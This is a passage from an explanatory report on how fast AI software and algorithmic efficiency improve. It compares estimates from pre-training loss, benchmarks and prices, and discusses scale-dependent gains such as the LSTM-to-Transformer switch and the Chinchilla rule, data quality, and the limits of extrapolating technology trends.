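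The most extreme failure comes from comparing Grok 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a trend means repeating the fivefold saving every month for a year:

5^12 ≈ 244 million-fold per year

The compute needed would then halve every 13 days. If GPT-5 had actually used two-fifths of Grok 4's compute, the yearly improvement would be 2.5^12, or about 60,000-fold. Errors of this kind are common in outside estimates, and a factor-of-two error in one estimate changes the yearly rate by a factor of about 4,000.

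More accurate data would not make the calculation reliable. The two companies developed their models in parallel, so the gap between release dates is almost no guide to how long the better methods took to develop. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its research, attributes GPT-5's low training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. Scher's main results leave out Grok 4 because its compute estimate is too uncertain. When he included all such models, the line for a score of 50 fell by a factor of more than 10^16 a year.

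### Catching up and moving the frontier

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catching up, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once some model already has it. Progress at the frontier is how much software improvements raise the best performance possible with a given amount of compute. Researchers can observe catching up directly, but to estimate frontier progress they have to guess how well older methods would have worked with amounts of compute that nobody gave them at the time.

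Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is achievable and, sometimes, roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use the leader's model to train their own, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT and used 3% as much compute in training. The apparent 33-fold gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT had to learn from. By itself, distillation does little to extend the frontier, because it needs a more capable model to learn from.

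Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore dropped distilled models from their main estimate. Scher kept them, reasoning that followers can learn from existing models. Counting distillation makes sense for estimating how soon a smaller group could reproduce a dangerous ability, but not for estimating how fast a leading lab could improve with a fixed supply of chips. Developers often don't reveal whether they used distillation, so nobody can exclude it completely.

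The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training altogether, so it misses real software gains and tends to be too low. Estimates from benchmarks include those gains but usually count only pre-training compute, so they understate the compute used for recent models and tend to be too high. Scher thinks the omitted compute is small for most of his models, at under 10% of pre-training compute, but large for some, including Grok 4.

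Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated for Epoch AI that early reasoning models had brought roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on difficult science and mathematics questions. This gain was a single step, not a yearly rate, and part of it depended on users running the models for longer. In one of Scher's own checks, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers.

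Mertens and colleagues show how much the two kinds of progress can differ. The compute needed to reach a modest 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. The best score rose from 30% with Llama 2 70B to 85% with GPT-4.5, while training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. In their equation, that growth in compute is enough to explain the entire rise.

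This somewhat overstates the case for compute, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards and its compute is an outside estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues reach a different split between compute and software. On their scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better software alone would have raised it by about 0.3. Reasoning models probably account for much of the difference, because they set every new record in the 2025 data after October 2024 and Mertens and colleagues excluded them.

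In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt a single rate. Using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, they estimated the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits estimated from earlier models also fit later models well. In mathematics the limit kept rising. If software had become several times more efficient at everything each year, the other limits should have risen too, unless scores were already levelling off near the top.

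### What falling prices measure

Prices offer a way to measure software progress without knowing a model's training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. This is better than comparing prices per token because reasoning models use many more tokens. They then measured how fast the cost of a given score fell, mainly among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

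To isolate the effect of software, they first kept only open-weight models, because anyone can download and run these, and competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost. They then allowed for hardware costs falling by 30% a year.

| Yearly fall in the price of a given score | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
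| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| The same, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 0.85-fold | 1.9-fold |

Their estimate of about threefold a year comes from the third row, where the 90% intervals are 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. The last row shows how much the result depends on choosing the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the adjusted price of a given science score did not fall (a factor below 1 is an increase), though the interval allows for a modest fall. Gundlach and colleagues prefer the best-value models because buyers can choose the cheapest option, and because the developers of other models may be aiming for speed or for abilities that the benchmark doesn't test.

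Unadjusted prices per token have fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark and the score. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), these figures also reflect hardware, pricing and a tradeoff between the compute used for training and the compute used for each answer. Developers can train a small model for longer than usual, or distil it from a large one, to make it cheaper to run. Using roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute for each answer tenfold. Prices can therefore fall without any improvement in methods if developers spend more on training.

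The same paper argues that measurements of training and of running models agree, since the hardware-adjusted price of running them fell 3.2-fold a year and the compute needed for pre-training fell 2.7-fold. This agreement adds little support to either estimate, because the two figures measure different things over different periods and neither is precise.

### The range at the end of 2026

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
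|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation for loss in pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, recalculated) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizons and compute | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 (95%, from Ho's guide) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks and compute | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Open-weight prices, adjusted for hardware | 3-fold | 1.4 to 7.9 (90%, two benchmarks) |
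| Scher, 2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200 (80%, around his overall guess of 20) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Equation with separate developer effects | about 3.5-fold | not given as a yearly rate |
| Ho and Berg for Epoch AI, 2025 | Comparison of reasoning models with earlier ones | 10-fold, once | none given |

In February 2026, Ho weighed most of this evidence and guessed that efficiency grows about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. His guess is higher than most of the individual estimates partly because several of them leave out some or all of post-training. He also cites a simpler comparison, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a general knowledge test. This implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

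Ho is unsure about the figure of tenfold a year. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would mean a million-fold gain, which seems too much for two designs that are not so different. Better data and gains that grow with scale may explain some of what the difference in designs does not.

Later work has not narrowed the range. *AI software progress* lists no newer estimate of the overall rate up to September 2026. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, quotes 3- to 60-fold a year from the studies by Ho and Scher. The difference matters greatly for policy. After three years, the low end of Ho's range cuts the compute needed for a given ability eightfold, and the high end 125,000-fold. The doubling times, 12 months and about two months, are much closer together, but they still differ more than hardware doubling times did between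 any two periods in Nordhaus's series.

### Adding up different kinds of gain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that there is a single quantity to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that three figures that seem to agree describe different processes. The figures are the 2024 halving time of about eight months, the threefold yearly fall in adjusted prices, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

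He divides the gains into five kinds. The first is improvement in the learning method itself, which he estimates at less than tenfold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the choice of sensible settings for it. The second is methods that let a model handle longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. The third is engineering that gets more out of particular chips. This work can't push a chip past 100% use, and it has to be redone when the hardware changes. The fourth is better data, including distillation, which he thinks explains most of the fall in prices. The fifth is new abilities, such as understanding images, that can't be measured as gains in efficiency.

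His strongest point is that some gains may be counted twice. Suppose a company is using 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because of problems connecting them. Its engineers then restore the figure to 60%. They might reasonably claim a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but an analyst who already assumed that the new chips would run at 60% of capacity would be counting that gain twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes gains like this. He stresses that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it, so this remains a guess.

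The objection matters less for estimating how much compute it takes to match an older model today, because any saving counts, but it matters a great deal for projecting the total, since the parts may slow down at different times. Byrnes illustrates this with Karpathy's figures for the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. He suggests this reduction might combine sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better data. The split is only a guess that fits the total, but it shows how much the yearly rate depends on which gains are counted. All the software gains together come to 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which would double efficiency about every 13 months. Better learning methods alone give 1.26-fold a year, which would double it about every three years.

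## Checking whether a gain depends on scale, baseline or data

Most estimates of yearly software progress in language models assume that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. This was not true in chess, where newer engines were adapted to bigger computers. Researchers have tested the assumption for language models by training old and new designs at a range of sizes.

### A gain that changes with compute

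Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single compute-equivalent gain with a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C). The team overlaps with the one that studied falling prices.

The shape of this function depends on how quickly each method's loss falls as compute grows. Part of the loss, E, remains however long a model trains. The rest usually follows a power law:

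Old method: L − E = a × C^(−α)

New method: L − E = b × C^(−β)

On logarithmic axes these are straight lines, and the exponents α and β set their slopes. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the lines are parallel and C drops out of the formula, so the gain is the same at every scale. For example, if both exponents are 0.1 and the old method's reducible loss is always 7% higher, the gain is 1.07^10, or about twofold.

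If the new method has an exponent of 0.1 and the old one 0.08, the lines diverge and f grows as C^0.2, so the gain increases tenfold with every 100,000-fold increase in compute. If the new method has the flatter line, its gain shrinks as compute grows, and beyond some point the old method is better.

### Small gains from most changes

The biggest change in language models over the period was that the Transformer replaced the LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, so a detail from 1,000 tokens back has to survive 1,000 updates. A Transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on the relevant ones.

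Developers have also made many smaller changes to the Transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effects of these changes with ablations, which remove or revert one component to see what it contributed. They used a model with only 3.6 million parameters and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
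| AdamW optimiser instead of the older SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original kind | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the network | 1.17-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05-fold |

Multiplying gains that were measured separately overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four components reverted at once. Based on separate ablations of those components, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Developers chose the components to work together, so reverting just one of them does extra harm. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, and a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

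When Gundlach and colleagues included the switch from the LSTM, the separate gains again multiplied to more than the combined gain. Their product was 21.7-fold, but the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer reduced the compute needed only 7.9-fold. Drawing on other studies, they estimate that the changes they did not test add less than a factor of ten. At small scale, they could therefore account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had calculated.

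### Steeper lines for Transformers

To see whether the rest appears at larger scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. With E set at 1.9, the fitted curves were

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Retro Transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The two Transformers have nearly parallel lines, so the changes since 2017 give a roughly constant gain. But over a millionfold increase in compute, the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would nearly double the modern version's advantage. The LSTM's line is much flatter.

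The next table applies the formula for f(C) to the LSTM and the modern Transformer. The result depends on whether the stated compute is the LSTM's or the Transformer's.

| Compute in FLOP | Gain if the LSTM has this compute | Gain if the Transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7-fold | 15-fold |
| 10^17 | 14-fold | 37-fold |
| 10^19 | 49-fold | 220-fold |
| 10^22 | 340-fold | 3,200-fold |

The two columns of gains correspond to Christiano's two chess matches. If the lines were parallel, the two gains in each row would be equal, but they differ almost tenfold at 10^22 FLOP. Only the first row is roughly within the range of the experiments.

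### How to divide a training budget

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, and it required no new architecture. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most extra compute into model size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to show it. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger, while the Chinchilla rule makes each about 3.2 times larger.

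Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction rather than measuring it. They assumed that DeepMind's equation for loss is right and worked out how much compute a developer following Kaplan's rule would waste. Their formula gives a gain of 2.6-fold at 10^16 FLOP, almost none at 10^19, 3.4-fold at 10^22 and about sevenfold at 10^23. The gain shrinks and then grows because Kaplan's rule was close to right at the scales where he had tested it.

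This may be why the mistake lasted until 2022. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake cost little until training runs became huge, and that finding it required paying for many large runs.

### What makes up the 3,360-fold total

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM, or 11.7 doublings. The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for about 10.3 of those doublings, or 88%. The other 1.4 doublings are a factor of about 2.7, which matches the 1.33-fold gain from the components of the Transformer multiplied by a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models. These models split part of the network into many "experts" and use only a few for each token.

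The total has changed between versions of the paper. The first version gave 6,930-fold, as did the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The 22,000-fold estimate is 3.2 times the older total and 6.5 times the newer one. Both totals are extrapolations, so neither gap should be given too much weight. The newer total also appears to apply the stated compute to the Transformer. If it were applied to the LSTM instead, the same curves would give a total of only several hundred-fold.

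The 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages 2.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 11 months. But most of it came from two changes that became more valuable as developers spent more on compute, rather than from a steady stream of new ideas.

### The same models with two rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept training mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design and only increased the compute, the gain over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, doubling every 17 months. Compared with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the same models would have a constant twofold gain, assuming that mixture-of-experts always halves the compute needed.

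The table shows this over five years, with compute growing 4.2-fold a year and an assumed starting gain of 1,000-fold over the LSTM.

| Year | Compute, relative to the start | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1,630-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 74 | 4,300-fold | 2-fold |
| 5 | 1,300 | 11,500-fold | 2-fold |

Nobody invents anything during these five years. The column rises because it compares each new model with an LSTM of the same scale, which no one would build and which falls further behind as scale increases. An analyst using this baseline could keep measuring exponential progress while developers got no benefit beyond that of the extra compute they bought.

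A rate of software progress is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a reference algorithm and how compute changes over time. Most statistical estimates for language models state neither. Ho and colleagues' equation has fixed exponents for size and data, so it assumes that the lines for different algorithms are parallel. If the lines actually diverge while compute grows steadily, the extra gain can only appear in the equation as an effect of time.

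Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates how much this matters, using the first version's totals for 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it did, the gain is 21,400-fold, a doubling every 6.7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it is 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months. Replacing the LSTM accounts for almost all of that 155-fold gain. Without that change, the gain at this scale is roughly the 2.7-fold from components and mixture-of-experts, or one doubling every 5.7 years, because the Chinchilla rule adds almost nothing there.

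Forethought concludes that limiting the size of training runs would slow software progress more than people had thought, because many improvements would never reach the scale where they help. It also concludes that trying to suppress algorithmic research while compute keeps growing would be less effective. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, for example, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so someone would soon notice.

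### Gains that grow, shrink or come from a weak baseline

The zero in the baseline example is probably too low. It assumes a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from other papers and did not test. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that this gain grows with compute, exceeding sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. They checked the prediction by training a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens.

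Their fitted coefficients imply that a design using about 3% of its experts at a time has an advantage over dense Transformers that grows by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, progress measured against dense Transformers would be about 15% a year instead of zero. Forethought also cites an estimate of a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP, so the size of the gain is far from settled. The point about baselines still holds, because 15% is far below 63%.

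Gains from better optimisers show the opposite pattern, shrinking as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual choice, with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW needed 1.4 times as much training as the best alternatives at the smallest size, but only 1.1 times as much at the largest. Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, was among the best alternatives. Some of the savings on the speedrun's small model may therefore mostly disappear in larger models, although developers of larger models have adopted Muon anyway.

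Wen and colleagues also found that much of the claimed progress in optimisers came from poor baselines. Several papers had reported new optimisers that were twice as fast as AdamW, but many of them had used an AdamW recipe borrowed from GPT-3 for the comparison. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only that recipe's learning rate doubled its speed. A new optimiser that is no better than AdamW can therefore appear twice as fast if the researcher doesn't tune AdamW's learning rate. Comparing optimisers before training ends can also mislead, because their ranking can reverse as the learning rate falls near the end.

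### How far the LSTM result can be trusted

The same worry applies to the LSTM, which is the baseline for the 3,360-fold total. Gundlach and colleagues started from a strong recipe published in 2017, but when they removed dropout, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the Transformer's entire measured advantage at small scale. Other settings might matter as much. They acknowledge that better tuning at every size could narrow the gap or change the slopes, and that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs.

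They did test LSTMs with two layers, which performed worse than those with one. Their Transformer's exponent agrees with an independent study that found values between 0.092 and 0.106. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Other studies therefore give some support to the finding that Transformers improve faster, but much less to the size of the difference.

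Extrapolation is the larger problem, because the LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 FLOP and the total applies to models around five orders of magnitude larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which over eleven years corresponds to doubling times of 15 and 9 months. Although the total varied widely, the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in every case.

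The statistical fit makes these estimates look more precise than they are. The error on each exponent is at most 0.001 because the points lie very close to a straight line over the range tested, but this doesn't show that the line stays straight outside that range. Even changing the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.0675, with everything else fixed, lowers the 3,200-fold gain in the earlier table by about a third.

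The result also doesn't apply to every network that reads text in sequence. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) studied xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. It consistently reached a lower loss than a Transformer with the same compute. The LSTM's flat line may therefore reflect that particular design, and the Transformer's gain would have looked smaller if researchers had developed better recurrent networks earlier. This doesn't contradict the historical comparison, because nobody had an xLSTM in 2017.

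The experiments also leave out much of what developers improved. Every model processed only 128 tokens at a time, so the results could not show the benefit of handling long documents, where rotary encoding and attention itself should help most. The experiments do not include post-training. Some changes, such as better normalisation, mainly stop large training runs from failing, a benefit that measuring compute efficiency at small scale mostly misses.

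In his February 2026 guide for Epoch AI, Anson Ho partly accepted the paper's argument, even though it undermines the way his own estimate treats progress. He thought it gave considerable support to the idea that scale dependence is one reason measured progress has been so fast. But he had doubts, because this is one paper, its extrapolation is what he called "heroic", and the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The yearly rate in the paper's first version, 2.23-fold, was also well below his own guess of tenfold. And AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't easily explain. Ho thought better data was a likelier reason.

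### Better data or better models

The LSTM experiments could not have measured gains from better data, because every model was trained on the same collection of web text. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the gains come from better data. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training method as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

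Spending on data fits Millidge's argument. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply AI labs with labelled data and expert answers, each had revenue of around $1 billion. But he describes his case as "theoretically just vibes" and offers no measurements. He also suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. That skill has little use, but the example shows that a gain from data depends on the test much more than a gain from, say, a faster optimiser does.

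He proposed training an old and a new design on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. In September 2026, two researchers published a version of this experiment for pre-training. They took one openly published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, built from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest was UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier selects from a far larger web crawl. Since loss on different datasets isn't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

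| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Model recipe only | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Product of the two | 44-fold | 1.88-fold |
| Both together, as measured | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Better data contributed 3.2 times as much as better recipes. But the combined gain was far smaller than the product of the two separate gains, as it was in the ablations. The measured rate for both together is barely higher than the rate for data alone, and their margins of error overlap (1.49 to 1.65 for both, 1.45 to 1.57 for data).

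How much of the gain is credited to each change therefore depends on which comes first, as it did for Rebel and Stockfish. If the data improves first, it brings a 12-fold gain and the new recipe adds only 25%. If the recipe improves first, it brings a 3.7-fold gain and the data then multiplies that by about four, so the two look almost equal.

The two researchers nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Both statements can be true, because effects that add in benchmark points need not multiply in compute. An extra point may take more compute at some scores than at others. The 88% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from one training run per combination, at about a third of the largest budget.

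There are good reasons not to apply these figures to leading models. The largest runs used around a thousandth of the compute Tian and colleagues used to test mixture-of-experts, and many recipe changes are meant to make bigger runs stable or longer texts practical. The researchers themselves think the main value of better recipes was to make large amounts of compute usable at all. They tuned little besides the learning rate. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because that variety didn't help with their simple English questions. A programming test might have ranked the datasets differently.

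Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web crawl. Selecting better text from a fixed stock can improve results only up to a point, and the experiment did not cover the synthetic data, expert answers and post-training exercises that labs now spend heavily on.

The gain from selecting text may shrink with scale. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared it with five filtered versions. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text. The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw sample than on almost any filtered version. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best with the raw sample if they trained on it for long enough. In the notation used earlier, the gain from filtering falls from above 1 to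 below 1.

These larger models could even learn from text that looks useless. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with all the words in random order, and a model with 330 million parameters performed better than it did without them. They suggest that scrambled sentences still show which words belong together.

The result applies when compute is plentiful and text is scarce, so that a model has to be trained on the same pages many times. Most developers have not been in that position. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on everything could overtake training on the output of one standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP. Forethought puts the largest training runs at about 10^26 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, that 10,000-fold increase would take a little under six years.

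## Testing whether a trend can be extrapolated

Projecting any of these rates forward assumes that the future will resemble the past. A forecaster can check this by fitting a trend to only the earlier data and comparing its predictions with the later data.

The NanoGPT speedrun fails this test because extrapolation would have predicted too much progress at first and too little later. From May 2024 to January 2025, contestants halved the record time about every two months. If that trend had continued, the record would have fallen from three minutes to under 25 seconds by July 2025, but it was still 174 seconds. A forecaster who then extrapolated from the slow progress of early 2025 would have expected a record of about 160 seconds in late October 2026, when Brunborg reached 6.7 seconds.

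### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this kind of test on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. Dropping them makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a forecaster at the time could not have known which costs would keep falling.

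Their model is a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The usual alternative is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat each year's distance from the line as noise. After a bad year, a forecaster using the straight line expects the cost to return to the line, while one using a random walk expects progress to continue from the new level. Because shocks accumulate in a random walk, forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

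In practice nobody knows it exactly. Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift as the average change over the last m years and extend it τ years ahead, which repeats any error in the drift τ times. The two sources of error together give

mean squared error / K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ comes from future shocks and the τ²/m from the error in the drift. The second term becomes the larger one when the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K as well. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of K:

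| Forecast horizon | 5 years of record | 10 years of record | 40 years of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 8.8 | 5.6 |

To get as many tests as possible, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After allowing for this, the predicted errors matched the actual errors well. Forecasts based on longer records were also more accurate, as expected if the underlying rates are stable. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

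They also found that technologies that improve faster are more volatile, which is discouraging for software. Their volatility, K, rises by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale.

### How hardware did

Hardware improved faster than almost everything else in the data. The last two columns below come from putting Farmer and Lafond's estimates for each technology into the version of their formula that allows for runs of good and bad years. The range is two standard errors either way.

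| Technology | Years of data | Time for cost to halve | K | Expected fall in cost over ten years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 1.4 years | 0.24 | 150-fold | 15 to 1,500 |
| DRAM memory | 37 | 1.5 years | 0.38 | 90-fold | 2 to 3,500 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 1.2 years | 0.32 | 330-fold | 12 to 9,400 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 1.9 years | 0.29 | 37-fold | 1.3 to 1,000 |

Even transistors, which have the steadiest record of the four, have a ten-year range that spans a factor of 100. If the analysis that Sims cites is right, the cost per transistor hasn't fallen for more than a decade, which is far outside that range. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are too small and rare to ruin forecasts. That holds on average across 53 technologies, but a forecast for any one of them could still be badly wrong.

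Comparing a trend with a rival curve doesn't necessarily show whether it can be extrapolated. Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units produced so far, instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law and from a trend over time nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Because production of most technologies grows roughly exponentially, the two curves give similar forecasts until that growth rate changes. AI has the same problem, because compute and research effort have risen together over time.

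### Joining short records into a long one

Longer records give better forecasts, so analysts may want to join several short ones, which is called splicing. This works when two technologies overlap for a while and do the same job. The analyst measures both in the same unit during the overlap and uses the ratio to connect the two series. Nordhaus could connect hand calculation to modern chips because a calculation per second means the same thing for a clerk, a vacuum-tube machine and a processor. But splicing can change the shape of a trend. Farmer and Lafond note that long records of computing show accelerating progress, so a constant rate may describe it fairly only over 50 years or less.

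One requirement for extrapolating a trend is "invariant units", meaning units that stay the same over time. A kilowatt-hour is a good example, while a television is a bad one because televisions have improved so much. Chess strength, image accuracy and language-model loss have no common unit. The tasks also don't overlap, since a chess engine can't label photographs.

Converting everything to compute-equivalent gains puts the results in the same unit but doesn't solve this problem. The comparison of Rebel with Stockfish gave an 800-fold gain in chess, and the AlexNet comparison gave a 44-fold gain in image classification. Multiplying them gives a 35,200-fold gain, but that figure doesn't describe the saving on any task.

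In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) combined 8,858 benchmark series into one index, much as a stock index combines shares. The index doubles about every two and a half to three years. But it rises both when models improve on a benchmark and when researchers introduce a new one, so it is hard to say what a doubling of the index measures. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Without equal steps, whether progress is getting faster or slower depends on the scale used.

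Time horizons are closer to a fixed unit, because METR measures them by how long tasks take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it did not retest any model from before 2023, so it joined its old estimates for those models to the new ones to compare long-run trends. It found the trend "somewhat sensitive" to the choice of tasks.

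Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

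### Have AI capabilities accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful recent comparison of rival curves. It used four measures: Epoch's index of general capability, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and a score based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI tested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted them to the earliest data, used them to predict the later results, then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off. It also checked whether dropping a single data point, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve did best.

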